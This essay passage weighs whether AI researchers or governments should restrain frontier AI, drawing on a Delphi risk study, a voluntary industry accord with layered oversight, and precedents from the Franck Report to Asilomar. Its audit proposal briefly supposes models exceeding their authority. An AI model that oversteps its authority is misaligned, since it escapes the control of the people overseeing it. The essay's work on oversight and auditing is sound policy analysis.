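Staff who stay and talk to journalists anonymously keep their access, but outsiders can't check what they say. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Casar responded to Mills's report by saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Testimony under oath, with legal protection against dismissal, would let researchers speak without resigning and let legislators question them and test the companies' account. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that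 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has called the fears a distraction but has also said that laboratories would have to shut if their models proved unsafe. Only people inside the laboratories are well placed to say whether the models have proved unsafe.

### Leaving the decision to governments

Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss applies to researchers as well as machines. Researchers may know best what AI can do, but that gives them no right to decide what kind of society everybody will live in. Under Robert Dahl's principle of affected interests, people affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in making them. A few hundred engineers who stopped or launched superintelligence on their own judgement would be acting as guardians of everyone else, even if their motives were good.

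Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They combine states' duty to protect the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm. Lawyers still dispute how far the principle binds states. The argument also fits subordination less well than extinction, because the people of the river towns are alive and healthy. A right to self-government would be a better basis for their claim.

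Experts mostly agree that governments should take much of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. They also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each one, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Responsibility combined a group's obligation to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm.

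Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received them for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts rated them among the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because the people who can prevent the harm are not the ones who would suffer most of it. The experts put the chance of catastrophic results by 2030 from the concentration of power, one of the 24 risks, at 18 per cent if organisations carried on as they were and 11 per cent if they took practical, affordable precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in damage or a comparable loss such as the collapse of democracy.

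The study doesn't settle what an individual researcher owes, because its ratings covered organisations, not individual employees. The ratings also covered only the next five years, so they left out later generations.

The main objection to waiting for governments is that they may not act, or may act in their own interest. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or require a particular method of testing, so each company has considerable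 freedom to decide how strictly outsiders examine it.

Amodei now wants a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Under his plan, the government could block an unsafe model. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, objects that the plan does nothing to align the officials who would hold this power. He has a commercial interest in light regulation, but Forethought has the same worry about heads of state. Courts and legislatures would need the power to overrule the regulator, and researchers would have to advise them so that they didn't rely only on the companies or the regulator.

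### What earlier scientists achieved

Scientists have tried most of these options before. On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Within days, a panel of four senior physicists advised that a demonstration was unlikely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

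The report failed in its immediate aim, though its warning of an arms race proved correct. By June 1945 the bomb was almost ready and belonged to the government, so the scientists had little left to withhold. They had more success afterwards, when members of the same circle helped to found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy. Congress created a civilian commission in 1946.

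When an engineer at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a wartime report that was useful for guiding missiles, Wiener refused and published his reply in The Atlantic Monthly in January 1947. He wrote that he didn't expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he admitted that the engineer could get the old report elsewhere, so withholding it was only a formal protest. Like George the chemist, Wiener stayed out of work he objected to and set an example, but missile research went on without him, and there is little sign that his refusal changed the result.

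In 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, but that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their funding.

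As far as anyone knows, scientists who worked openly observed the suspension. It asked them to give up a few experiments for a short time. Few laboratories could do the work, most of those that could depended on public money, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry to object. But the agreement did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly using genetic engineering to develop weapons.

AI researchers in 2026 are in a weaker position than the biologists were, because private companies pay for most of the work and compete to sell the results. But their position is stronger than that of Franck's group, because the machine they fear doesn't exist yet and their employers still need them. Asilomar suggests asking for something specific and temporary that a funder or regulator can enforce. A 90-day wait before new models help build their successors would fit that description well if every leading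 laboratory had to observe it.

### What would show that restraint works

A company's announcement that it has paused is weak evidence that anything has changed, because projects slip for ordinary reasons and the company can present the delay as caution. An outside auditor could find out more if the leading laboratories gave it their training schedules under seal. If one of them then announced a delay, the auditor could see whether the others kept to their plans, slowed down too or sped up to take advantage.

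Auditors would also need to check what the delay had achieved. Anthropic's count of 18,000 fixes doesn't measure how serious the faults were or how many remain. A better test would be to give the same tasks to models trained before and after the delay and count how often each exceeds its authority. If the later model does so just as often, the delay has postponed the danger without reducing it.

A company's behavior when restraint hurts its business would be especially informative. If Anthropic extended its delay past January while a rival was ahead and its own share price was falling, people would have good reason to take its other promises more seriously. If staff at several laboratories refused to work on the same kind of training run, their employers' response would give a clearer picture of researchers' bargaining power. The employers might cancel the run or find substitutes, and if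 those substitutes were machines, the refusal would have come too late.

To protect later generations, restraint must lead to something that lasts after the researchers have retired, such as a law that a future company can't waive, or a public authority that can stop a system and has practised doing so. If the six weeks that Anthropic gained lead to nothing of that kind, they will only postpone the river towns' subordination.
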